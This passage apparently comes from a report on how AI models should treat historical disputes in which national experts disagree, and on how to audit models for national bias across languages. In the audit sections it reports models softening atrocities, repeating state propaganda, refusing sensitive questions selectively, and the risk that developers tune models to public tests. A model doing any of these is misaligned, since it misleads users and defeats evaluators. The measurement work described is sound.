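> Some people almost certainly stayed when the Roman army and administration left in the 270s, because archaeologists have found settlements and burials that continued afterwards. Nobody has established whether today's Romanians descend mainly from them. Most Romanian historians think they do, while most Hungarian historians think the Romanians' ancestors were Latin speakers who moved north across the Danube centuries later. Historians and linguists in other countries are divided. Few written sources mention Latin speakers in the region for centuries after the withdrawal, and specialists draw different conclusions from place names and from words that Romanian shares with Albanian. Politicians have used both theories in arguments over Transylvania,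 but neither settles who should govern it today.

This answer gives a conclusion where the evidence supports one and leaves the rest open. Saying only "historians disagree" would have hidden that conclusion. The Romanian theory comes first because it concerns the earlier period, and it should also come first when the answer is written in Hungarian. The answer doesn't call the theories equally likely, because disagreement among historians doesn't show that they are. It names the missing evidence, so a reader knows what kind of discovery could change the answer. The last sentence separates a question of values from the history without accusing either country's historians of writing for politicians.

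### Should a model rule or only report?

In the first answer, the model decides between the two positions, although it could have only described them. Many people would prefer a description, partly out of respect for users' autonomy. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey instructions only when they fitted its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason for a model to avoid judging whether Turkey should apologise, but a weaker reason to avoid judging facts, because telling users what the officials' letters contain doesn't make their moral or political choices for them.

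A better reason for restraint is that many people use the same model. For *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others read accurate ones by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. On a five-point scale from conservative to liberal, readers' opinions on related issues averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o's default version. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls such effects modest but says they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. A wrong ruling would also reach everyone who asked, whereas newspapers and teachers tend to make different mistakes.

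But those summaries moved opinions even though they weren't meant to persuade anyone, so refusing to pick a side would not remove this influence. The influence can also be helpful. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias (2026)* examined 41,331 summaries of articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and found that they were broadly accurate and less politically biased than the articles. This is only mild reassurance, because summarising one article is easier than judging between two countries' historians.

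The main argument for saying which side is right is that reporting both sides also implies something about the evidence. Terzian (2025) argues in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* that when a trusted outlet reports that A said one thing and B said the opposite, its audience can reasonably infer that both are credible and that the evidence is divided. That inference can be false even if every sentence in the report is true. Terzian describes how, during Britain's 2019 election, BBC television news reported Boris Johnson's claim to be building 40 hospitals alongside Jeremy Corbyn's rebuttal. The BBC had already concluded on its own fact-checking page that the 40 hospitals were not being built. A model that has reached a well-supported conclusion but reports only the two positions misleads its readers in the same way.

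Experiments support this worry. Koehler showed 393 people how a panel of American economists had voted on an issue. On one question, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 2 percent disagreed. Some participants also read one short comment from each side. On lopsided issues like this one, they saw much less agreement among the economists, even though they had the exact percentages in front of them. The comments changed little on issues where the economists were divided. Showing the percentages before or after the comments made no detectable difference.

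Numbers alone may therefore not be enough, but a plain statement about the evidence can help. In *When fairness is flawed* (2022), Megan Imundo and David Rapp found that reading arguments against climate science lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the mainstream view was presented too. The effect disappeared when people then read a statement about the weight of evidence. "If you can remind people about the consensus view, they take that up," Rapp told Northwestern University (2022). *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* also found that information about the consensus was the best protection against falsely balanced articles. But it notes that an earlier study by Sander van der Linden and colleagues found that misinformation cancelled the benefit of such information.

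Stating a consensus doesn't seem to override readers' own judgement either. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change (2024)* told some of its 10,527 participants that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. Their estimates of scientific agreement became more accurate by almost half a standard deviation, but their own beliefs about climate change moved by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and their support for public action didn't directly change. The message also worked for people who trusted climate scientists less. But the samples were not representative, and about two thirds of participants had a degree. Climate science also rarely involves national pride the way a dispute over a country's founders does, so someone who hears that their own country's historians are wrong may react more strongly.

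On questions of fact, a model should state a conclusion flatly if it holds under any reasonable assumptions about the experts, and should say "the evidence leans towards" it if the case is weaker. The bar for a flat statement should be high because so many people read the same answer. If experts disagree about a label, the model can say whether the case meets a stated definition, and if they disagree about values, it should report the experts' views. It should also give its reasons and the dissenters' best argument, so that readers can judge for themselves whether to reject its conclusion.

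### Should the answer depend on the user's country?

Online maps already vary with the user's location. According to DW, the German broadcaster, Google Maps shows "Arabian Gulf" to users in nearby Arab countries and "Persian Gulf" to users in Iran. Al Jazeera's *Gulf of Mexico or Gulf of America?* reports that users in India see Kashmir inside a solid border as part of India, while users elsewhere see a different outline. It quotes an expert who thinks Google adopted "Gulf of America" because it wants to keep doing business, not because it agrees with President Trump. Local law matters too, since India makes it a crime to publish a map of the country that differs from the official one.

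Varying a place's name by country is different from varying how a border is drawn. Iranians and Saudis who use different names for the same water can still agree about where it is. But in Google's published key, solid lines mark undisputed boundaries and dashed lines mark disputed ones, so the solid line shown to Indian users falsely indicates that there is no dispute. Users in Pakistan can see on their own screens that there is one.

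Even a name can imply a claim. Fortune reports that Mexico's government argues "Gulf of America" should apply only to the part of the gulf above the United States' continental shelf. A model that uses the local name should mention the other one whenever the user's question touches on the dispute.

There are good reasons to adapt text to the reader's country. People understand an explanation better when it uses names and examples they know, and an elected parliament has a stronger claim than a foreign company to decide what pupils study. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that includes the local curriculum. It says that localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". An AI tutor in Estonia can reasonably spend far more time on the Soviet annexation of 1940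 than a tutor in Brazil, but if a pupil asks whether Estonians joined the Soviet Union freely, tutors in Estonia, Brazil and Russia should all give the same answer.

A developer can check whether a difference between answers is acceptable by imagining that two users in different countries compare them. If only the names or examples differ, neither user has reason to complain. If one user was told that a massacre took place and the other that historians are unsure, at least one received a misleading answer.

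| What changes with the country | Compatible with honesty? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language, tone and familiar examples | Yes | Comparing a medieval king with one the reader studied at school |
| Amount of background | Yes | Explaining to a Brazilian, but not to a Hungarian, how Romania gained Transylvania |
| Place names | Yes, with the other name where the dispute matters | "Balhae" in Korean, "Bohai" in Chinese |
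| What local schools teach or local law requires | Yes, if the answer says whose teaching or law it is | "Russian schoolbooks credit Popov" |
| Information left out because of a law | Only if the answer says so | A notice that the law restricts part of the answer |
| The conclusion, its confidence or the balance of evidence | No | Calling the intent behind the Armenian massacres certain in Yerevan and doubtful in Ankara |
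| Whether a dispute exists | No | A solid border around Kashmir for Indian users only |

Legal restrictions are the hardest case. OpenAI promises to state in each response what type of information it removed and why, without disclosing the information itself, and to mark anything it added. This prevents users from mistaking a censored answer for a complete one, but it works badly if the remaining text still supports a false conclusion. Suppose a court in Turkey ordered a developer to remove every estimate of Armenian deaths above 300,000. If the model gave the official figure with a short notice at the end, many readers would still believe the figure. It would be more honest to give no figure and say that a court order prevents a full answer.

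If a law also forbids the notice, the model should decline the question in that country. A refusal at least gives the user a reason to look elsewhere, unlike a confident false answer, though OpenAI is right that refusing to discuss a subject can itself support the official story.

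## Testing whether a model favours one nation's experts

A developer can adopt good rules about experts and still not know whether its model follows them. To find out, someone has to ask the model the same questions many times in several languages and compare the answers. Researchers, journalists and governments have run such tests. Most measured something close to deference but not quite the same, such as which inventor a model names or whether it repeats a state's false claim.

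### What changes with the language of the question

The most detailed audit is about inventors. In June 2026 Guey and colleagues sent 1,380 fixed questions about their 21 disputes to eleven models, five times each. Some questions were open ("Who invented X?"), and others named two candidates and were asked with the names in both orders. Two AI models then recorded whom each of the 75,896 answers named, and neither coded its own answers.

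Only 4.6 percent of answers presented one claimant as settled fact and named no rival. But the language of the question affected who appeared. In Russian, the models named Alexander Popov in 85 percent of answers about the radio, compared with 48 percent in the other languages. The share of answers naming Bi Sheng, China's claimant to printing with movable type, rose from 79 to 98 percent in Chinese, and the share naming the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont rose from 66 to 81 percent in Portuguese. Across all the claimants, asking in a claimant's own language multiplied the odds of a mention by 1.80, with a plausible range of 1.33 to 2.43. For the average claimant, this was an increase of only about six percentage points.

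Models named some claimants no more often when answering in the language of the claimant's country. Nicolae Paulescu, Romania's claimant to the discovery of insulin, appeared in 68 percent of answers in Romanian and 69 percent of answers in other languages. Models named a single person more often in the insulin dispute than in any other, doing so in almost a quarter of their answers about it.

The audit counts an answer as naming Popov even if it calls his claim weak, so its counts don't measure endorsement. The models replied in the language of the question 99.2 percent of the time, so the audit can't show whether reading Russian or writing it led them to name Popov. No human coders checked the annotators' work.

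Guey and colleagues included magnetic resonance imaging as a control. Its main claimants are all associated with English, so no national contrast should appear. The results mostly showed none, but the British physicist Peter Mansfield appeared in 98 percent of answers in English and 94 percent of answers in other languages. A gap of three or four points for one claimant is therefore weak evidence of national bias.

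In the Romanian history study of October 2025, Cocu and colleagues asked 13 models to judge statements rather than give names. They presented 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian, and asked for a yes or no, a score from 1 to 10 and a short essay. One statement was that Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918. The answers in Hungarian agreed with the models' overall consensus at a rate of only 0.38, where 1 is full agreement. Part of this may be due to the word "predominantly". Romanian speakers made up a little over half the population in the 1910 census, and people can disagree about whether a bare majority is predominant.

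The models also gave inconsistent answers within a single language. When Cocu and colleagues asked the same yes-or-no questions four times, the four answers matched in only 75 percent of cases in English and Hungarian, and in 81 percent in Russian. A tester who asks once in Romanian and once in Hungarian will mistake some of this random variation for national bias.

### Does the developer's country matter?

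In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2026), Maarten Buyl and colleagues compared models developed in different regions. They asked the models, mostly from 2024, to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and assessed how favourable each description was. Models from different regions differed in how favourably they described the figures, and so did the same model in different languages.

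Another audit suggests that models don't always favour their own country. *Do language models favor their home countries?* compared how DeepSeek, GPT-4o-mini, Grok and the French model Mistral rated six world leaders on several policy issues. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three models did, but it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi. Mistral rated Macron no higher than the other models did. DeepSeek's ranking alone would suggest that it favoured France, so a tester also needs to compare ratings across models.

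Both audits measured attitudes to politicians. Their results are a reason to test for deference but can't replace that test, because a model could favour a president without giving that country's historians extra weight.

### When a government promotes a false account

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested five mid-sized models from 2024 and early 2025 on 500 events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote an accurate account and a distorted one that a government or movement had promoted. They then asked the models for eleven kinds of text about the event, including a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post.

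With neutral requests, between 10.6 and 31.6 percent of answers departed from the accurate account, depending on the model. The models seldom stated the distorted version as fact. More often they left out or softened the worst of what happened, as when a writer calls a famine caused by a state "agricultural difficulties". Social media posts and museum labels were among the least accurate texts, while fact checks and textbook passages were among the most accurate. A developer who tests only plain questions may therefore miss much of the problem.

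When asked for the distorted version, the models supplied it 80.7 to 96.9 percent of the time. For someone who wants to know which experts a model believes, this is less alarming than it sounds, because a person who asks for one side of a debate knows the result is one-sided, though other readers of the text may not.

Newer chatbots did fairly well when tested on state propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test by NPR, the American broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. In July 2026 they asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed that the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled, and every chatbot corrected the premise. On average,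 the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

All 15 stories in this test came from America's rivals, so it can't show whether the same chatbots would resist a false story from Washington or London. A Google spokesperson also objected that people rarely ask such questions. The test was in English, and the language may matter. NPR describes a study in *Nature* which found that models described China's government more positively when the question was in Chinese, and that the same was true of other countries with little media freedom and their languages.

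This can happen through the choice of sources. When NewsGuard asked DeepSeek in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, it cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had. In NPR's English test, ChatGPT was asked about such a petition and warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. These were different chatbots, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of language.

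*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western chatbots. Most of the difference came from refusals. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a similar result from *PNAS Nexus*, in which Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60 percent of 145 sensitive questions, while Western models refused at most 3 percent. A tester should therefore report refusals and false answers separately.

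### Governments as testers

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when tested in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and the share was very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI's comparison also included GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and two versions of DeepSeek R1.

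NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that DeepSeek's 2025 models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated them in 5 percent of English responses and 12 percent of Chinese ones. When CAISI (2026) evaluated the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, it published results on capability and cost but none on narratives.

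The United States competes with China in AI, and its testers at CAISI chose which talking points to count. They published no matching test of how often models repeat the American government's talking points. The comparison between American and Chinese models therefore calls for some caution. The comparison between languages is more reliable because CAISI used the same talking points in each. A slanted list could make Kimi look worse in every language, but it wouldn't easily explain why the figure was almost four times as high in Chinese as in English.

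CEPA, an American think tank, reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek left out key information about Estonia's security. Like the South Korean agency that tested DeepSeek on the Northeast Project, the Estonian service knows its subject well and has a stake in the result.

The table shows which models the main audits cover. Most of these models have successors, so the exact percentages may not apply to the chatbots people use now.

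| Audit | Models tested | Languages | Who set the standard for a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guey and colleagues | Eleven, mostly from early 2026, such as GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Twelve | Nobody; it counts which claimants appear |
| Cocu and colleagues | Thirteen, including Llama 4 Scout and Kimi K2 from 2025 | Four | The researchers, with advice from one medievalist |
| Ortu and colleagues | Five, from 2024 and early 2025 | English | The researchers, without historians |
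| Buyl and colleagues | Mostly from 2024 | Six | Nobody; it compares models' assessments |
| NPR | Six chatbots as they stood in July 2026 | English | NewsGuard's fact-checkers |
| CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking and four others, all from 2025 | Four | A US government agency |

### What the developers measure

Anthropic tests its models for political bias with pairs of opposite requests. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, such as one request to defend Democratic healthcare policy and another to defend Republican policy. An AI grader checks whether the two replies are equally helpful, whether they mention opposing views and whether the model refuses either request. For equal helpfulness, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 percent, GPT-5 89 percent and Llama 4 66 percent.

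This test doesn't cover national splits. Anthropic says it focused on current American politics and did not test international contexts. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans the same while accepting whatever American historians of both parties believe about Hiroshima.

A developer could adapt the method by asking a model for the best case that Bohai was an independent kingdom and the best case that it was a Tang province. But equal treatment is the wrong goal when the evidence strongly favours one side. A model could score high for even-handedness by writing equally convincing essays arguing that the Soviets shot the prisoners at Katyn and that the Germans did, without ever mentioning what the documents show. The method suits questions about labels and values, and questions of fact that are still open.

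OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a broader test, with 596 prompts that check 225 points from the company's specification. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer from 1 to 7, and an answer passes if the median of five gradings is at least 6. GPT-4o passed 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent.

Guo and Wolfe mention no prompts about experts who divide by country. Their test averages fewer than three prompts per point, so it would reveal little about such disputes even if it included one. They call the test a "low-resolution view" of how well models follow the specification. It also can't settle questions the specification leaves open, such as whose acceptance of a view counts.

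Outside researchers have also tested whether models follow their developers' published guidelines. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, none newer than GPT-4.1's generation, using 20 prompts for each statement in three companies' guidelines. When each company's own model did the grading, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's guidelines 84 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 74 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64 percent. Some of these differences may reflect how strict each grader was.

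### Designing a test for national splits

A tester should choose the disputes first, because a biased selection can decide the result. If every question involves a false claim from Moscow or Beijing, a model that always sides with Western experts gets full marks. The test should also include disputes in which Western governments or scholars were wrong, such as the one over abuse in Britain's Kenyan camps, disputes between countries unconnected to the developer, and a few questions on which experts everywhere agree.

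Each question should then appear in the languages of both countries and in at least one other. Portuguese is a useful baseline for Bohai, because few Portuguese speakers have a stake in the dispute. Native speakers should check that translation hasn't changed the question, since a word for "kingdom" in one language may imply more independence than its counterpart in another. Guey and colleagues suggest varying the question's language while keeping the answer's language fixed. If a model asked in Russian to answer in English still mentions Popov more often, the effect comes from the question's language, but if the rate drops back to 48 percent, it comes from the answer's language.

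#### Swapping the countries

A tester can invent a dispute and swap the names "Korea" and "China" between runs. Swapping them in a real question doesn't work well, because the evidence about the two countries differs. In the invented dispute, the model reads a file about a medieval kingdom with extracts from two chronicles, the views of 100 historians in one country and 200 in the other, and a description of the laws the historians work under. Korea has the 100 historians and China the 200 in half the runs, and the names are swapped in the other half. Everything else stays the same, so a consistent change in the conclusion comes from the countries' names.

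One objection is that the names carry real information. A model may have learned that Chinese historians risk more by dissenting than South Korean ones do, and it would be right to use this. The file should therefore describe each country's laws, access to archives and treatment of dissenters, so that the model can rely less on memory. The tester should also include pairs such as France and Britain, where historians have similar freedom. If the model still favours British historians, differences in freedom to publish can't easily explain it.

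For real disputes, the tester can make a milder swap by changing the question's premise. For example, the tester can ask why China claims a Korean kingdom and, separately, why Korea claims a Chinese province. A fair model challenges both premises or neither.

#### Scoring the answers

A reference answer works best as a list of points, because two good answers can differ in wording and length. For Bohai, the list could include the Tang title of 713, the separate foreign policy, the uncertainty about the founders' origin, both names for the state and the criterion behind each label. Graders record which points an answer contains, what it concludes and how confident it sounds. They should also record its length, because in the audit of inventors, models that gave shorter answers named fewer claimants and so looked more one-sided.

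The tester should check that answers are complete before grading them, because an unfinished answer may stop before it reaches the second country. In tests by Guey and colleagues, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 finished only about 23 percent of its answers with its default settings, because it used up its output limit on internal reasoning.

Graders need different origins because their judgments differ widely. When Ortu and colleagues had different judges grade the same answers by GPT-4.1-mini, one marked 8 percent as inaccurate and another marked 28 percent. Ahmed and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash graded leniently and GPT-4.1 harshly, and that both slightly preferred their own answers. In an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them only remarked that the issue was complex, while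 Claude marked such pairs down. In a test about experts who divide by nationality, a grader like GPT-5 would reward evasive answers.

A panel of AI judges could include an American, a Chinese and a European model, with the writer of each answer hidden from all three. These models often make the same mistakes, so historians from both countries should grade a sample as well. Ortu and colleagues checked their AI judges by having five people grade 30 answers, and the AI majority matched the human majority 86 percent of the time. Thirty answers are too few to show whether the judges do worse on some countries than on others.

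Finally, the tester should keep some questions secret, because a developer could train a model to give perfect answers about Bohai without changing how it treats any other dispute. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro roughly level with the leading American models on tests that DeepSeek had reported itself. On CAISI's wider set, which included private tests, it performed more like a model from eight months earlier.

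### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a tester asks about the radio 100 times in Russian and 100 times in other languages, and the model names Popov 85 times and 48 times. The gap is 37 points. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is

√[(0.85 × 0.15)/100 + (0.48 × 0.52)/100] ≈ 0.061

or about 6 points. The usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 times this, so the gap is 37 points, give or take 12. Chance alone is a poor explanation for it.

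Small gaps take far more work. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual threshold, the tester needs roughly this many answers in each language:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent and 0.84 gives the 80 percent chance of detection. The test needs about 4,400 answers in each language (n) to detect a difference between rates of 50 and 53 percent, but fewer than 400 for rates of 50 and 60 percent.

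The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated answers about one dispute are not. If a model has learned that Marconi invented the radio, it will mostly answer "Marconi" even when asked a thousand times. Those thousand answers measure very precisely how the model answers that question, but they are little evidence of how it treats Russian claims in general.

The formula for the effective number of experts also applies to a model's answers. If a test collects 220 answers on each of 20 disputes, and answers about the same dispute correlate at 0.3, each set of 220 counts as 220/(1 + 219 × 0.3), or about 3.3 independent answers. The full 4,400 answers are then equivalent to about 66 independent ones.

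Comparing languages within each dispute removes part of this problem, because when everyone names the same person, they do so in both languages. But the effect of language also varies between disputes, as the cases of Popov and Paulescu show. Suppose its standard deviation is 7 points, close to the spread among the claimants in the inventors audit. Detecting an average gap of 3 points then takes about 7.85 × 7²/3², or 43 disputes, however many times the tester asks about each. Guey and colleagues allowed for this by treating the dispute as the unit when they calculated their margins, which is why the range around 1.80 is so wide for an audit with almost 76,000 answers.

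Running many comparisons also produces false alarms. A tester who checks 21 disputes in 12 languages makes 252 comparisons. At a 5 percent threshold, about 13 of them will look significant even if the model has no bias. The tester should decide in advance which comparison matters most and treat the others as leads to follow up with new questions.

### What each failure looks like

Some failures appear as soon as one compares two languages. Others stay hidden because the model makes the same mistake everywhere.

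| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The model follows the language of the question | Its conclusion or confidence changes between Korean and Chinese by more than it changes between repeated runs in one language |
| It follows the largest body of text | It gives the same one-sided answer in every language, and leaves out points that the reference answer includes |
| It follows its developer's country | Models from one country resemble one another and differ from foreign models, especially on disputes involving that country |
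| It applies a double standard | Its verdict on an invented file changes when two countries swap places |
| It accepts the user's premise | "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" gets an explanation, while "Did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" gets a denial |
| It creates false balance | It sounds as unsure about Katyn as about the founders of Bohai |
| It omits or softens facts | The killers, the death toll or a whole event disappears in one language or one kind of text |
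| It refuses selectively | It declines questions that embarrass one government and answers similar ones about others |
| It buries the correction | A true caveat comes only after several paragraphs that repeat the false claim |

NPR found an example of the last failure. When the testers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot's warning that it could find no official confirmation came in the sixth paragraph, so a grader who only checks whether a caveat exists would pass this answer.

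A Chinese model may agree with Chinese historians because of their scholarship or because of legal restrictions. Refusals and stock phrases suggest restrictions, particularly if they also appear on unrelated subjects that the same law covers. Neither sign is conclusive, and the developer can usually find out the reason more easily than an outsider can.

### Who writes the reference answer when experts disagree?

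None of the audits fully solves this problem. Ortu and colleagues gave every event one factual and one revisionist account. That works for the Katyn massacre, but for the origin of Bohai's founders, the tester would have to decide in advance which country's historians were the revisionists.

The language comparison and the country swap need no reference answer, so a tester can run them on any dispute. But they are not enough, because a model that always gives the Chinese account of Bohai, or always the Korean one, passes the language comparison.

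For the rest, a tester could assemble historians from both countries and several outsiders who read the sources. They need to agree only on which facts a fair answer includes and which questions it should leave open, which is often easier than agreeing on who is right. Joint commissions have already done some of this work. On Nanjing, a panel could start from the points about the massacre that appear in both the Japanese and Chinese papers, and add why estimates of the deaths differ. Where the historians can't agree, each side can write a short statement of its case. Graders then check whether the model describes both cases in terms their supporters would recognise, as Anthropic already asks Claude to do in American politics.

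If the panel has to be unanimous, a historian who works in Turkey might block a sentence about Ottoman intent in 1915 because of Turkish law rather than the evidence. The reference answer would then become vague, and models would lose marks for being accurate. A majority text with signed dissents is better, though it gives more power to whoever picks the panel.

A tester who doesn't trust any single panel can score the model's answers against three lists, one from country A's historians, one from country B's and one from outsiders. If the model matches A's list 90 percent of the time when asked in A's language but 30 percent of the time when asked in B's, its answers depend on the language of the question. If it matches A's list 90 percent of the time in both languages, it favours A's experts. These scores show which experts the model follows, but whether it is right to follow them depends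 on the evidence.

Testers can do without the panel by using disputes that documents have since settled. A tester can rewrite the Katyn case with invented countries and places, and give the model only what an outsider could have known in 1980, including the unanimous Soviet historians and the two forensic experts who recanted. A model that weighs testimony well should conclude that the country standing in for the Soviet Union was probably guilty. The test should also include cases that reveal whether a model is too suspicious, such as one where historians agree under a memory law and are right. Because a model may recognise the real event, the tester should ask afterwards which event the story resembles and drop any case the model identifies. When a government is about to open an archive, testers can also record models' answers beforehand and compare them with the released documents, which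 no model could have read.
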